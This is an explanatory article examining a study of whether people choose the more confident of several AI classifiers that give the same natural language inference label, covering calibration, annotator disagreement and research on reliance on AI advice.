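# Do people prefer the more confident of two AI models that give the same answer?

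## What can differ between two models that give the same answer?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of categories, called labels, such as "spam" and "not spam". Most modern classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most probable one. Two classifiers can therefore return the same label with quite different probabilities, and a person who sees those probabilities may prefer one model to the other, with or without good reason. *Quantifying Divergence for Human-AI Collaboration and Cognitive Trust* (Kural, Gebeşçe and colleagues, 2023) reports a user study that gave people this choice. The participants worked on natural language inference, a standard test of how well AI systems understand text, and the examples below use the same task.

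### Natural language inference

In this task, a person or program reads a premise, such as "A woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones", and a hypothesis, such as "A woman is listening to music", and decides what the premise implies about the hypothesis. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) defines the three possible labels by truth values. The label is entailment if a true premise means the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it means the hypothesis must be false, and neutral if the hypothesis could be either.

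By that definition the headphones pair is neutral, because the woman may well be listening to music but could have a podcast on, or nothing at all. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines neutral as all the cases that are not entailment or contradiction. The label therefore covers hypotheses that are very probably true and ones that are very probably false, so two people who both answer "neutral" may disagree about whether the hypothesis is likely to be true.

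People also disagree about the label itself. The best-known collection of such pairs is the Stanford corpus, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Paid workers read a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. They never saw the photo but could use their knowledge of the world. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and the official label was the one that at least three of the five people had chosen. In the headphones pair, three of the five chose entailment. When Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) gave the same pair to 100 new annotators in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, 93 chose neutral and 7 chose entailment.

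Carelessness explains some of this disagreement, but much of it occurs between careful annotators. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports a boat sinking in the Atlantic. A reader who assumes that both sentences describe the same event will label the pair a contradiction, while a reader who doesn't will label it neutral, and neither has made a mistake. Researchers call this kind of disagreement among competent annotators human label variation.

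### Three models that all answer "neutral"

Suppose three models label the headphones pair. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The *hard label* is the single answer a model or person gives, usually the one with the highest probability. Here it is "neutral" in every row. The *label distribution*, or soft label, is the whole row of probabilities, one for each label, which add up to one. *Confidence* is the probability a model gives to its own hard label or, for a chatbot, the certainty it states in words.

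Models A and B differ in confidence, 0.95 against 0.60. B and C have the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently. If "neutral" turns out to be wrong, B's numbers make entailment seven times as likely as contradiction, and C's reverse that ratio. Anyone who sees only "neutral, 60%" cannot tell B from C, or either of them from a model that splits the remainder evenly. One pair in the Stanford corpus has such an even split, with three votes for neutral and one for each of the other labels, which makes 0.20, 0.60, 0.20. High confidence leaves less room for these differences, since A has only 0.05 to share between the other two labels.

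A model's confidence can also change while all its answers stay the same. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of label k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Scores of 1.95, 2.49 and 0, for instance, yield B's probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Temperature scaling multiplies all the scores by the same positive number β before they are converted to probabilities, which makes the probabilities sharper (β above 1) or flatter (β below 1). Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is equivalent to raising each probability to the power β and rescaling the results to add up to one. With β = 5.5, model B's distribution becomes roughly 0.05, 0.95, 0.00. B now has A's confidence but is no better at reading sentences. Temperature scaling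 never changes the order of the labels, so the hard label and the accuracy stay the same, and no value of β can turn B into C.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Whether 0.95 is too high depends on how often the model is right when it reports 0.95. *Calibration* is the match between the two. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, the condition for perfect calibration is

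P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

*Overconfidence* is stated confidence above the rate of correct answers. If model A reports 0.95 confidence on each of a hundred pairs and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. If it reported 0.60 and got 70 right, it would be underconfident. Judging either requires many answers, because a single right or wrong answer cannot show that 0.95 was the wrong confidence to report.

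Researchers usually summarize the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sort the model's predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Guo and colleagues measured an error of 16.5% for a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. So two models can differ greatly in confidence and still get the same answers right.

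A low calibration error does not make a model useful. The three labels are about equally common in the Stanford corpus, so a program that assigned each label a probability of about one third for every pair would be close to calibrated without using any information from the sentences.

The standard test also checks only the top label. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, contrast it with multi-class calibration, a stricter condition that requires every probability in the distribution to match the frequency of its label. Suppose models B and C always output their rows in the table on 1,000 pairs, and the correct label is neutral for 600 of them, entailment for 350 and contradiction for 50. Both models report 0.60 and are right 60% of the time, so both have perfect confidence calibration. Only B meets the stricter condition, because C swaps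 the probabilities of entailment and contradiction, an error the standard test can't detect.

### Where the numbers come from

The row "0.35, 0.60, 0.05" could be the output of a classifier, percentages that a chatbot wrote, or shares of human votes. The three would look identical on a screen but measure different things.

A classifier computes its probabilities with a softmax, and their meaning depends on how it was trained. Developers commonly train on one label per example and reward the program for putting probability on that label. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers then interpret a probability of 0.60 either as the chance that the model's answer is correct or as the share of people who would choose that label. They ask whether a user who sees the same probability for every label should conclude that all the answers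 are plausible or that the prediction is not to be trusted. The user can't tell from the numbers alone, and Baan and colleagues find that common explanations of calibration are loose enough to fit either interpretation.

A chatbot's "confidence" can mean at least two things. One is the probability of the tokens in its answer, which are the small pieces of text a language model produces, each with a computed probability. The other is the percentage it writes when a user asks how sure it is. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to explain why these can differ even in a perfect model, since the right number depends on the model's purpose. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates ordinary text will produce "heads" about as often as people write it, which has little to do with this coin. A model built to give the best single guess should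 put all its probability on "heads", since guessing heads every time is right most often. Only a model that reports the odds explicitly should output 60%.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five openly available language models had given to questions from four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated percentage fixed, and recomputed the probability of the answer's tokens after different preceding text. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of five language models, stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token probability on the same questions, and even further above accuracy.

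A stated percentage can reflect a confidence signal inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found such a signal in Google's Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after the answer, before the model reached the point of reporting its confidence. When they transplanted the signal from a low-confidence answer into the processing of a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The signal also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain. Stated confidence and token probability overlap, but one model's stated 90% and another model's token probability of 0.9 are different quantities.

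Vote counts also hide the doubts of individual voters. Nie and colleagues told uncertain annotators to choose the best category. If 100 people each think neutral is 60% likely, all 100 will vote neutral and the resulting distribution will be 0, 1, 0. If 60 people are certain of neutral and 40 are certain of entailment, the distribution will be 0.40, 0.60, 0, although nobody had any doubt. Some researchers therefore ask each person for more than a vote. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), annotators give their own probabilities, which the researchers then combine. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, doubt that people are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty, so they ask for "yes", "no" or "unsure" on every label. The distribution then depends on how much weight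 the researcher gives "unsure". Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 for a scrawled digit contributes 0.50 and 0.50 if both replies have equal weight, and 0.67 and 0.33 if "unsure" counts half.

These meanings can conflict. Imagine a program that looks up the human vote shares for each pair and reports them as its confidence. Its top label is always the majority label, so by the usual scoring it is never wrong. But on a pair that split the annotators 60 to 40, its confidence is only 0.60. That is an accurate report of how people answer but far too low as a forecast of whether its top label will match the official one, so the standard test counts the gap between 0.60 and perfect accuracy as an error. Baan and colleagues calculated this calibration error in a 2022 paper, using pairs from the Stanford corpus with 100 votes each. It was 0.25 for the program that reproduced the human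 vote shares and 0.14 for an ordinary trained classifier.

### Matching, choosing an adviser and following advice

A person might do any of three things with models A, B and C, and "preferring" a model could mean any of them.

One is *matching*, which means picking the output closest to one's own view. Researchers can measure closeness with a divergence, a number that measures how different two label distributions are. Suppose a reader of the headphones pair thinks neutral is 60% likely, entailment 30% and contradiction 10%. She will match B, while a reader who is almost certain of neutral will match A. The second reader's choice shows how sure she is, but it doesn't necessarily show what she thinks of confident models, since she might believe A's high confidence is a fluke. Kural and colleagues asked for a match on each question, and asked about collaboration and trust separately at the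 end.

*Choosing an adviser* is a decision about future questions. If the same reader will be paid for each correct label on fifty new pairs and may use one model's help, she has reason to care about accuracy and calibration. Resemblance to her own opinion then matters only if it helps predict accuracy or calibration. Without a track record, she may rely on the *confidence heuristic*, the habit of taking a source's confidence as a sign of its knowledge or accuracy. That would lead her to choose A, even though B better matches her own opinion. The choice would be good if A's confidence reflects better judgement, but pointless if A is only a sharpened version of another model with the same accuracy.

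*Following advice* concerns how a reader's answer changes when she commits to a label, sees a model's output and then answers again. *Reliance* is how closely her final answer follows the advice. It can be high even when the advice is bad. It can also be high for a model she would not have chosen, since people often have no say in which system advises them.

If she began with "neutral", all three models agree with her, so they can change only how sure she feels. If she began with "entailment", all three disagree with her, and an experimenter can check whether she switches more often after seeing A's confidence of 0.95 than after seeing B's 0.60. B and C would look the same to her if she saw only the top label and its confidence, but the full distributions would show that B gives her original answer a probability of 0.35 and C gives it 0.05.

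## What did people choose when models agreed on the label but not on the confidence?

Kural and colleagues asked 100 people to make 50 choices each, much like the one between models A, B and C. When several options had the same top label, participants mostly picked the most confident one, but they picked less confident ones more often on questions that many participants got wrong. Both results come from one paragraph in the discussion section of a paper that is mainly about whether people want to work with AI models that resemble them. The preprint dates from December 2023, and a ten-page version appeared in 2025 in the extended abstracts of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Neither version's abstract mentions the two results.

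### What the participants did

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They needed a college education, a good command of English and an approval rate of at least 90% on the site. Kural and colleagues started with 159 people and kept 100. One of their rules excluded anyone who got fewer than 60% of the answers right, though they don't say how many of the 59 it excluded. The average payment was £4.00, and the median participant took 35 minutes.

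Participants read definitions of the three labels, took a ten-question quiz, and saw the correct answers with explanations. They then moved on to the study's 50 questions, each of which paired a premise with a hypothesis. In one, the premise described a little boy opening gifts among children and adults, and the hypothesis was "The boy is being punished". Each question came with label distributions from five unnamed sources, in an order that changed from question to question. Participants picked one distribution and rated the question's difficulty from 1 to 10. They got no feedback on these answers until the end, so they had little chance to learn which source was reliable.

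Under the guidelines, participants were to select the option that "reflects your confidence in labels". They were therefore picking the option that matched their own confidence, not the model they would rather take advice from. The guidelines also describe the options without mentioning AI models, so some participants may not have known until the end that the options came from models.

Kural and colleagues took each participant's label and confidence from the option they chose, rather than asking for them directly. A person who picked 0.05, 0.95, 0.00 had therefore answered "neutral" with a confidence of 0.95. This measure is rough because people could choose only among the percentages on the screen. Suppose a participant was 80% sure of neutral, and the only two neutral options gave it 0.98 and 0.55. She would pick the first because it is closer to her opinion, even though it overstates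 her confidence by 18 percentage points. Someone who was 70% sure would pick the second.

### The five sources

| Source | What it was | Accuracy on the original 90 pairs | Accuracy on the final set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random baseline | Random percentages | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| TF-IDF | Simple classifier based on word counts | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| LSTM | Neural network design from 2016 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
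| RoBERTa | Language model from 2019, with further training on the task | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Davinci | General language model from 2022, with no further training | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Earlier annotators | Combined answer of many people, for comparison only | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The TF-IDF classifier used the words of both sentences, weighted by how distinctive they are. The LSTM, a neural network that reads text one word at a time, also compared the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis. Kural and colleagues trained these two models and RoBERTa on the Stanford corpus, leaving out the pairs that participants would see. Davinci is text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The researchers asked it whether one could infer the hypothesis, with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as possible answers, and translated these into entailment, neutral and contradiction.

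All of these models are old and far less capable than current ones, which most people use as chatbots that answer in prose rather than in rows of percentages. Davinci also had the highest average confidence that Kural and colleagues report for any of the models, 0.94, but it was right on only 42% of the final questions. The study excluded participants who scored below 60%, so its sample could not include anyone who picked Davinci's option every time.

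### How the researchers chose the questions

Kural and colleagues began with 90 pairs from the Stanford corpus on which four of the five original annotators had agreed. They avoided unanimous pairs because they thought these were too easy to reveal differences between the models. The pairs almost certainly come from Lalor, Wu and Yu, who drew exactly 90 such pairs at random, 30 for each label, for *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016). The folder of model data in *cogeval*, the public data release from Kural and colleagues' group, GGLab, is named "SNLI-lalor".

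Lalor and colleagues had collected 976 usable answers to each of their 90 pairs, and people often disagreed. At least two-thirds of the annotators chose the same label for only 61% of the pairs, compared with 82% in a second set, where the original five annotators had been unanimous. In one of the 90 pairs, a man is sweeping trash outside a large statue, and the hypothesis is "A man is on vacation". The official label is contradiction, but a reader could easily defend neutral.

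To suit people's attention spans, Kural and colleagues cut the 90 pairs to 50. They first removed every pair on which two or more models gave the same label with a confidence above 0.95. This was sensible, because a choice between 0.97 neutral and 0.99 neutral reveals very little. But it also removed many of the easier questions. The LSTM and RoBERTa had been slightly more accurate than the earlier annotators' combined answer, and now they were less accurate than it. To try to keep the original ranking, the researchers added seven pairs that the models got right and the combined human answer got wrong, which brought all three to an accuracy of 0.72.

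The counts in the preprint don't add up. It reports that 43 pairs were removed, which would leave 54 questions (90 − 43 + 7), but the participant guidelines specified 50. Most likely, 43 is the number of pairs that remained, since 43 plus 7 is 50. The accuracies in the table for the final set also point to 50 questions. They are all multiples of 0.02 (1/50), and no whole number of correct answers out of 54 rounds to 0.42.

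The earlier annotators' combined answer was wrong on 14 of the 50 questions (an accuracy of 0.72). The researchers had added seven of those because the combined answer was wrong. As a result, questions that mislead people make up 28% of the final set, compared with 19% of the original 90. The final set was also harder for the models, and the TF-IDF classifier did worse than random guessing among the three labels.

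The new participants did better than the earlier annotators. They averaged 70% individually, and their most common answer was right on 42 of the 50 questions (84%). That answer must have matched the official label on at least six of the 14 questions that the earlier annotators had missed. The new participants did better partly because the 60% rule removed the least accurate people.

### How often the most confident option won

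Every question had five options but only three possible labels, so at least two options shared a top label. Participants who favoured a shared label could choose between different levels of confidence in it. Kural and colleagues report that 67% of participants chose the most confident model's answer "for 97% of the cases".

This could mean that 67 of the 100 people picked the most confident option nearly every time, while the other third behaved differently. It could also mean that on 97% of the questions, about 67% of participants picked the most confident option. In that case there may be no such division, and every participant might have picked that option about two-thirds of the time. It is unclear from the preprint which is meant.

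In either case, people chose the most confident option in roughly two-thirds or more of the relevant picks. How far that exceeds chance depends on how many options shared a label. Someone choosing at random would pick the most confident option half the time from two and a third of the time from three. Kural and colleagues don't report how often there were two, three or more.

The quality of the less confident options also matters. One of the five sources was random, so its percentages would rarely resemble the opinion of anyone who had understood the sentences. A participant who preferred RoBERTa's 0.90 to the random baseline's 0.45 may have been avoiding a strange distribution rather than seeking a confident one.

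Kural and colleagues see the result as support for an earlier finding by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues that people more readily accept advice from a highly confident AI. But participants in Kural's study were matching options to their own opinions, not receiving advice, so choosing the more confident option may show only that they were sure of the answer.

### Which way participants moved from their matched model

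After the 50 questions, Kural and colleagues matched each participant with the model whose label distributions were closest overall to those the participant had picked. They matched 60 people with RoBERTa, 34 with the LSTM, 6 with Davinci, and nobody with the random baseline or the TF-IDF classifier. For each group, they calculated how often participants picked the matched model's option and how often participants picked another model's option with the same label but higher or lower confidence.

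| Matched model | Participants | Picked the matched model's option | Same label, higher confidence | Same label, lower confidence | Sum of the three | Reported agreement on the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 60 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 34 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Davinci | 6 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The sums are within 0.01 of the reported agreement on the label, a difference that rounding can explain. So the three kinds of pick cover all the questions on which a participant chose the same label as her matched model. On the remaining 30% or so, she chose a different label, so comparing confidence would mean little.

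Participants in the RoBERTa group strongly favored higher confidence. Out of 50 questions, the average participant picked RoBERTa's own option on 12 or 13, a more confident option with the same label on 20, and a less confident one on only 2 or 3. The LSTM group favored higher confidence only slightly, picking a more confident option on 8 questions and a less confident one on 7. The Davinci group was evenly split, but it had only six people.

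Across all 100 participants, weighted by group size, about 30% of picks went to a more confident option than the matched model's and 8% to a less confident one. The RoBERTa group made four-fifths of the higher-confidence picks, and without it the apparent preference for confidence nearly disappears.

Some of the difference between the groups must come from the options people were given. RoBERTa had the lowest average confidence of the three matched models, at 0.80, so other models often had room to be more confident. Davinci averaged 0.94, which left very little room for other models to be more confident. The even split in Davinci's group is therefore poor evidence that those six people didn't care about confidence.

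The LSTM is harder to explain this way, because its average confidence of 0.83 was close to RoBERTa's. But an average doesn't show how often another model gave the same label with more confidence, and the preprint doesn't report this. Suppose the LSTM group had a more confident option on 10 questions and a less confident one on 40. Choosing the more confident option 8 times and the less confident one 7 times would then show a strong preference for confidence. If the more confident option had instead been there on 40 questions and the less confident one on 10, the same choices would show a strong preference for caution.

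Kural and colleagues grouped participants by the same picks that the table counts, so the table also can't show that there are two kinds of people, one drawn to confidence and the other not. A participant who often picked the LSTM's own distributions was likely to be put in the LSTM group, and one who kept picking far more confident options was likely to be put in another.

When two options have the same label, picking the more confident one cannot make a participant's answer less accurate, but it can make her overconfident. The options the RoBERTa group picked had an average confidence of 86%, while the group was right on 69% of the questions, a gap of 17 percentage points. RoBERTa's own gap was 8 points. The gap was 14 points for the LSTM group and 25 for the Davinci group. These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the same people would be on ordinary pairs, since the researchers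 removed many easy questions. Participants also had little reason to avoid high percentages, because the preprint mentions no reward for good calibration.

The table also allows a partial check on the "97% of the cases" figure. On average, participants picked an option with the same label as their matched model's but lower confidence on about 4 of the 50 questions, so those picks can't have been the most confident available for that label. If 67 people really chose the most confident option 97% of the time, they can have made at most one or two such picks each, and the other 33 must have averaged at least nine. That is possible, but Kural and colleagues don't mention such a sharp split.

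The other interpretation, that the 97% is a share of questions, also has a problem. The 97% can't be a share of all 50 questions, because 48 out of 50 is 96% and 49 out of 50 is 98%. It would have to come from a smaller set, such as 33 out of 34. GGLab released human data along with the model data, so recounting the participants' picks could show which interpretation is right.

### Questions that many participants got wrong

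Across questions, Kural and colleagues found a correlation of -0.41 between the number of times participants picked a less confident model and the share of participants who answered correctly. This correlation (Pearson's r) measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from -1 to 1. Participants tended to pick less confident models more often on questions that fewer people got right.

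The relationship is moderate. Squaring the correlation gives 0.17, so differences in accuracy account for about 17% of the variation between questions in how often people picked less confident options. Chance and the particular percentages shown could account for some of the rest.

The preprint gives neither the number of questions behind the correlation nor a p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance alone could produce such a result. If all 50 questions went into it, a 95% confidence interval is easy to work out. The standard method converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

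z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 - r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n - 3)

For r = -0.41 and n = 50, the 95% confidence interval is about -0.62 to -0.15, calculated using Fisher's z (-0.436, with a standard error of 0.146). With 34 questions, it would be about -0.66 to -0.08. The true correlation is therefore probably negative, but it could be anywhere from weak to fairly strong.

This calculation assumes that the questions were a random sample, but Kural and colleagues had added seven pairs because people had got them wrong before. If the new participants also found those pairs hard, adding them widened the range of accuracy across the questions, which usually strengthens a correlation. The correlation might well be weaker in a random selection of pairs from the Stanford corpus.

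The correlation also compares questions rather than people. Suppose that out of 100 participants, 90 get one question right and 40 get another right. A correlation of -0.41 suggests that participants will tend to pick less confident options more often on the second question. It cannot show whether those picks came from the 40 people who were right or the 60 who were wrong, or whether the people who made them felt unsure.

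Kural and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model's label distribution becomes important when people are uncertain. They used accuracy to measure uncertainty, but people can feel certain and still answer a misleading question wrongly. Participants also rated difficulty from 1 to 10, which would have been a closer measure of uncertainty, but the correlation does not include those ratings.

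## Why did people pick less confident options on questions they more often got wrong?

The simplest explanation is that participants were following instructions. Kural and colleagues had asked them to match their own confidence, so participants who felt unsure had reason to pick a less confident option, whatever they thought of the model. The models may also have been less sure on hard questions, which would have changed the options participants saw. The researchers interpret the result to mean that people care more about a model's full label distribution when they are uncertain.

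### Unsure people may have been reporting their doubt

The three invented models all answer "neutral" to the headphones pair. A is 95% confident, while B and C are 60% confident but lean towards different second choices. One simple measure of how far a participant's view is from each model's is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

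| Participant's own view (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairly sure: 0.04, 0.92, 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Unsure: 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Both participants would answer "neutral", but the first matches A and the second matches B.

If this explanation is right, people who picked the less confident option felt unsure about that particular question, whether or not they got it right. They should also prefer the option whose probabilities for the other answers match their own doubts, so the unsure participant in the table should pick B, not C.

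But low accuracy is only a rough sign of doubt. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people label each of 225 pairs from the Stanford corpus and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was lower on pairs that split them three to two (4.67) than on pairs where all five agreed (5.39), but it was still fairly high. Many of the participants who got a misleading question wrong may therefore have picked a confident option with the wrong label. If participants picked less confident options to report their own doubt, their difficulty ratings should predict those picks better than accuracy does.

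### Hard questions may have come with different options

The pattern could also appear if people's confidence never changed. Suppose a participant is always 80% sure of neutral. If the two neutral options have confidences of 0.85 and 0.50, she will pick the more confident one. If they have confidences of 0.97 and 0.75, she will pick the less confident one. If pairs like the second are more common on hard questions, people will pick the less confident option more often on those questions. Less confident picks should then increase as much among people who feel sure as among people who don't, and the correlation should disappear once researchers adjust for the options on offer.

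This explanation holds only if the models' confidence depends on how hard people find a question, and in natural language inference the two are weakly related. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that can read both text and images, and found a median correlation of 0.235 between model and human uncertainty on the text pairs. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2020) compared classifiers' confidence with agreement among five annotators on two collections of pairs. The correlations were 0.08 and 0.14 for the fastest classifiers and reached 0.32 for the most accurate ones. Models do make more mistakes on pairs people disagree on. Nie and colleagues found that most models were at most 60% accurate where human agreement was lowest. But a model can be very confident when it is wrong, as Davinci often was.

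A rough calculation suggests that the options alone are unlikely to account for the whole correlation. If accuracy were related to the picks only through the models' confidence, and both links were linear, then

r(accuracy, picks) = r(accuracy, model confidence) × r(model confidence, picks)

The last term cannot be larger than 1. If the link between accuracy and model confidence is about 0.24, the result can't be stronger than -0.24, which is weaker than the -0.41 that Kural and colleagues found. This difference isn't decisive, because -0.24 is within the 95% confidence interval for their result, and the average confidence of several models may follow difficulty more closely than one model's does. The link can also be stronger in other tasks. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found correlations of 0.28 to 0.47 between people's confidence and that of three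 image classifiers, but they had distorted the images, which made the task harder for both people and classifiers.

The seven questions that Kural and colleagues added did have different options. A new participant who repeated the earlier annotators' mistake had to change her label to pick either of the models that had been right, presumably the LSTM and RoBERTa. Any option with her label came from Davinci, the word-count classifier or the random baseline.

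The number of options that share a label also matters, and could have the opposite effect. When four options share a label, three are less confident than the top one, compared with only one when two share it. Models probably agree more on easy questions, so people would have more chances to pick a less confident option there. Researchers should be able to check this with the public data by calculating how many less confident picks random choice would produce on each question, then seeing whether the excess over that number still rises as accuracy falls.

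### Unsure people may have wanted to see the alternatives

Someone torn between neutral and entailment might find B more useful than A, because B's distribution shows that entailment is a serious possibility. If that was why participants picked less confident options, unsure people should prefer such a model even when choosing a source of help, and should want to see all its probabilities, not just the top one.

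The study gave participants no reason to choose on this basis, because all five distributions were already on the screen and picking one revealed nothing new. Participants also did not answer the question again afterwards, so they couldn't use the alternatives to improve their answer. These picks are therefore weak evidence that unsure people value a full distribution, though they may well do so. Reporting doubt is the most plausible of the three explanations, because the instructions already explain why an unsure person would pick a less confident option.

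### Difficult questions and less able people

It would be easy to read the correlation as evidence that less able people prefer less confident models. But it compares questions, and a comparison of people could come out the other way. In this invented example, each participant answers 25 easy and 25 hard questions:

| Group | Easy: right | Easy: less confident pick | Hard: right | Hard: less confident pick | Overall: right | Overall: less confident pick |
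| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More accurate half | 100% | 10% | 60% | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Less accurate half | 80% | 10% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone | 90% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 25% |

People chose the less confident option 10% of the time on questions with 90% accuracy, rising to 40% on questions with 50% accuracy. But the more accurate half of people chose it more often than the less accurate half, perhaps because they notice when a question is hard.

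Tejeda and colleagues used a standard method, item-response modelling, to separate a person's skill from a question's difficulty. Their equation for the probability p that a person answers a question correctly is

log(p / (1 − p)) = s × a − d

where a is the person's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question distinguishes between people of high and low ability. Fitting it requires each person's answer to each question. With the same kind of data, researchers could test whether less confident picks depend on ability, difficulty or both.

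Even then, the 60% accuracy rule would limit what they could learn from Kural and colleagues' participants. It removed everyone who got fewer than 30 of the 50 questions right, so the sample contains few people of low ability. This narrow range makes a relationship across people harder to detect, especially since luck would typically move a score on 50 questions by 5 or 6 percentage points. The rule could also have removed people with opposite habits, because those drawn to Davinci's confident answers and those who clicked at random would both have scored badly.

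The published averages are weak evidence against the idea that less able people prefer less confident models. The Davinci group was the least accurate, at 66%, and picked the most confident options, with an average confidence of 0.91. But the group had only six people, and the researchers had grouped people by these same picks.

### Unsure people rely more on AI advice

In experiments, people follow an AI's advice more often when they have low confidence in their own answers. Tejeda and colleagues asked people to sort noisy images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven", with help from one of three classifiers. In one experiment, 75 people first gave an answer and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then saw the classifier's output, with darker green marking more probable categories, and could change their answer. They were most likely to switch to the classifier's answer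 when they were unsure and it was confident. In the other experiment, 60 people saw the advice alongside the image, and a statistical model of their choices suggested the same pattern.

Self-doubt seems to matter even when the AI's confidence is hidden. *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a follow-up with 135 participants, 69 of whom saw only the classifier's top answer. Overall, participants switched less often when they were more confident in their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the same tendency in 206 cases where 27 participants had initially disagreed with an AI. Participants' higher confidence in their own answers was associated with lower odds of adopting the AI's answer (an odds ratio of 0.58), even after accounting for whether the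 person and the AI were right.

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give the clearest numbers. They had 121 people predict whether a company's share price would rise or fall after reading a short summary of a call between its managers and analysts. Participants answered on a slider from -100 (decrease) to 100 (increase), then saw an AI prediction with a randomly assigned stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, and answered again. Over 2,420 decisions, they accepted the AI's prediction this often when it contradicted their own:

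| Participant's confidence | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |

Acceptance was highest when participants were unsure and the AI's stated accuracy was high. But the higher stated accuracy raised acceptance by 14 percentage points among confident participants, compared with 5 among unsure ones. Some of the effect of self-confidence comes from the slider. A person who starts at 10 has to move only a little to cross zero and count as accepting the AI's prediction, while one who starts at 90 has to abandon a strong opinion.

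The largest of these studies of advice is *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025). In its first experiment, 200 people wrote plans for four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Before each one, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7. They could then ask to see a plan written by GPT-4, and did so 81% of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The two effects did not interact, so there was no sign that self-doubt mattered more to people who thought highly of the AI. The AI itself reported no confidence, so the ratings of it measure only what people thought of it.

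Relying more on AI advice when unsure makes sense only if the advice is good enough. In another image experiment, with 132 participants, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, found that the classifiers were often wrong on images people were unsure about. Participants still did much better on those images than they would have by always copying the classifier. They were judging everyday objects and got feedback after every image. The participants who predicted share prices were much worse at telling good advice from bad. When unsure, they accepted 41% of the AI's correct predictions and 43% of its wrong ones.

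### Matching a model and asking it for help

These results don't conflict with the less confident picks, because the tasks were different. The less sure people are, the less confident a model must be to match their confidence. But they may also find a confident adviser more attractive, since it might have information they lack.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. Most of the advice experiments measured how often people switched to an AI's answer after disagreeing with it. Kural and colleagues had people choose between options with the same label, so the choice could not change anyone's answer.

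### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would start by asking participants for their own probabilities for the three labels, before they see any model's output, because AI output can change how sure people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence, and that the effect could persist after the AI was gone. In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, with 300 people, randomly assigned AI advice also raised participants' confidence in themselves.

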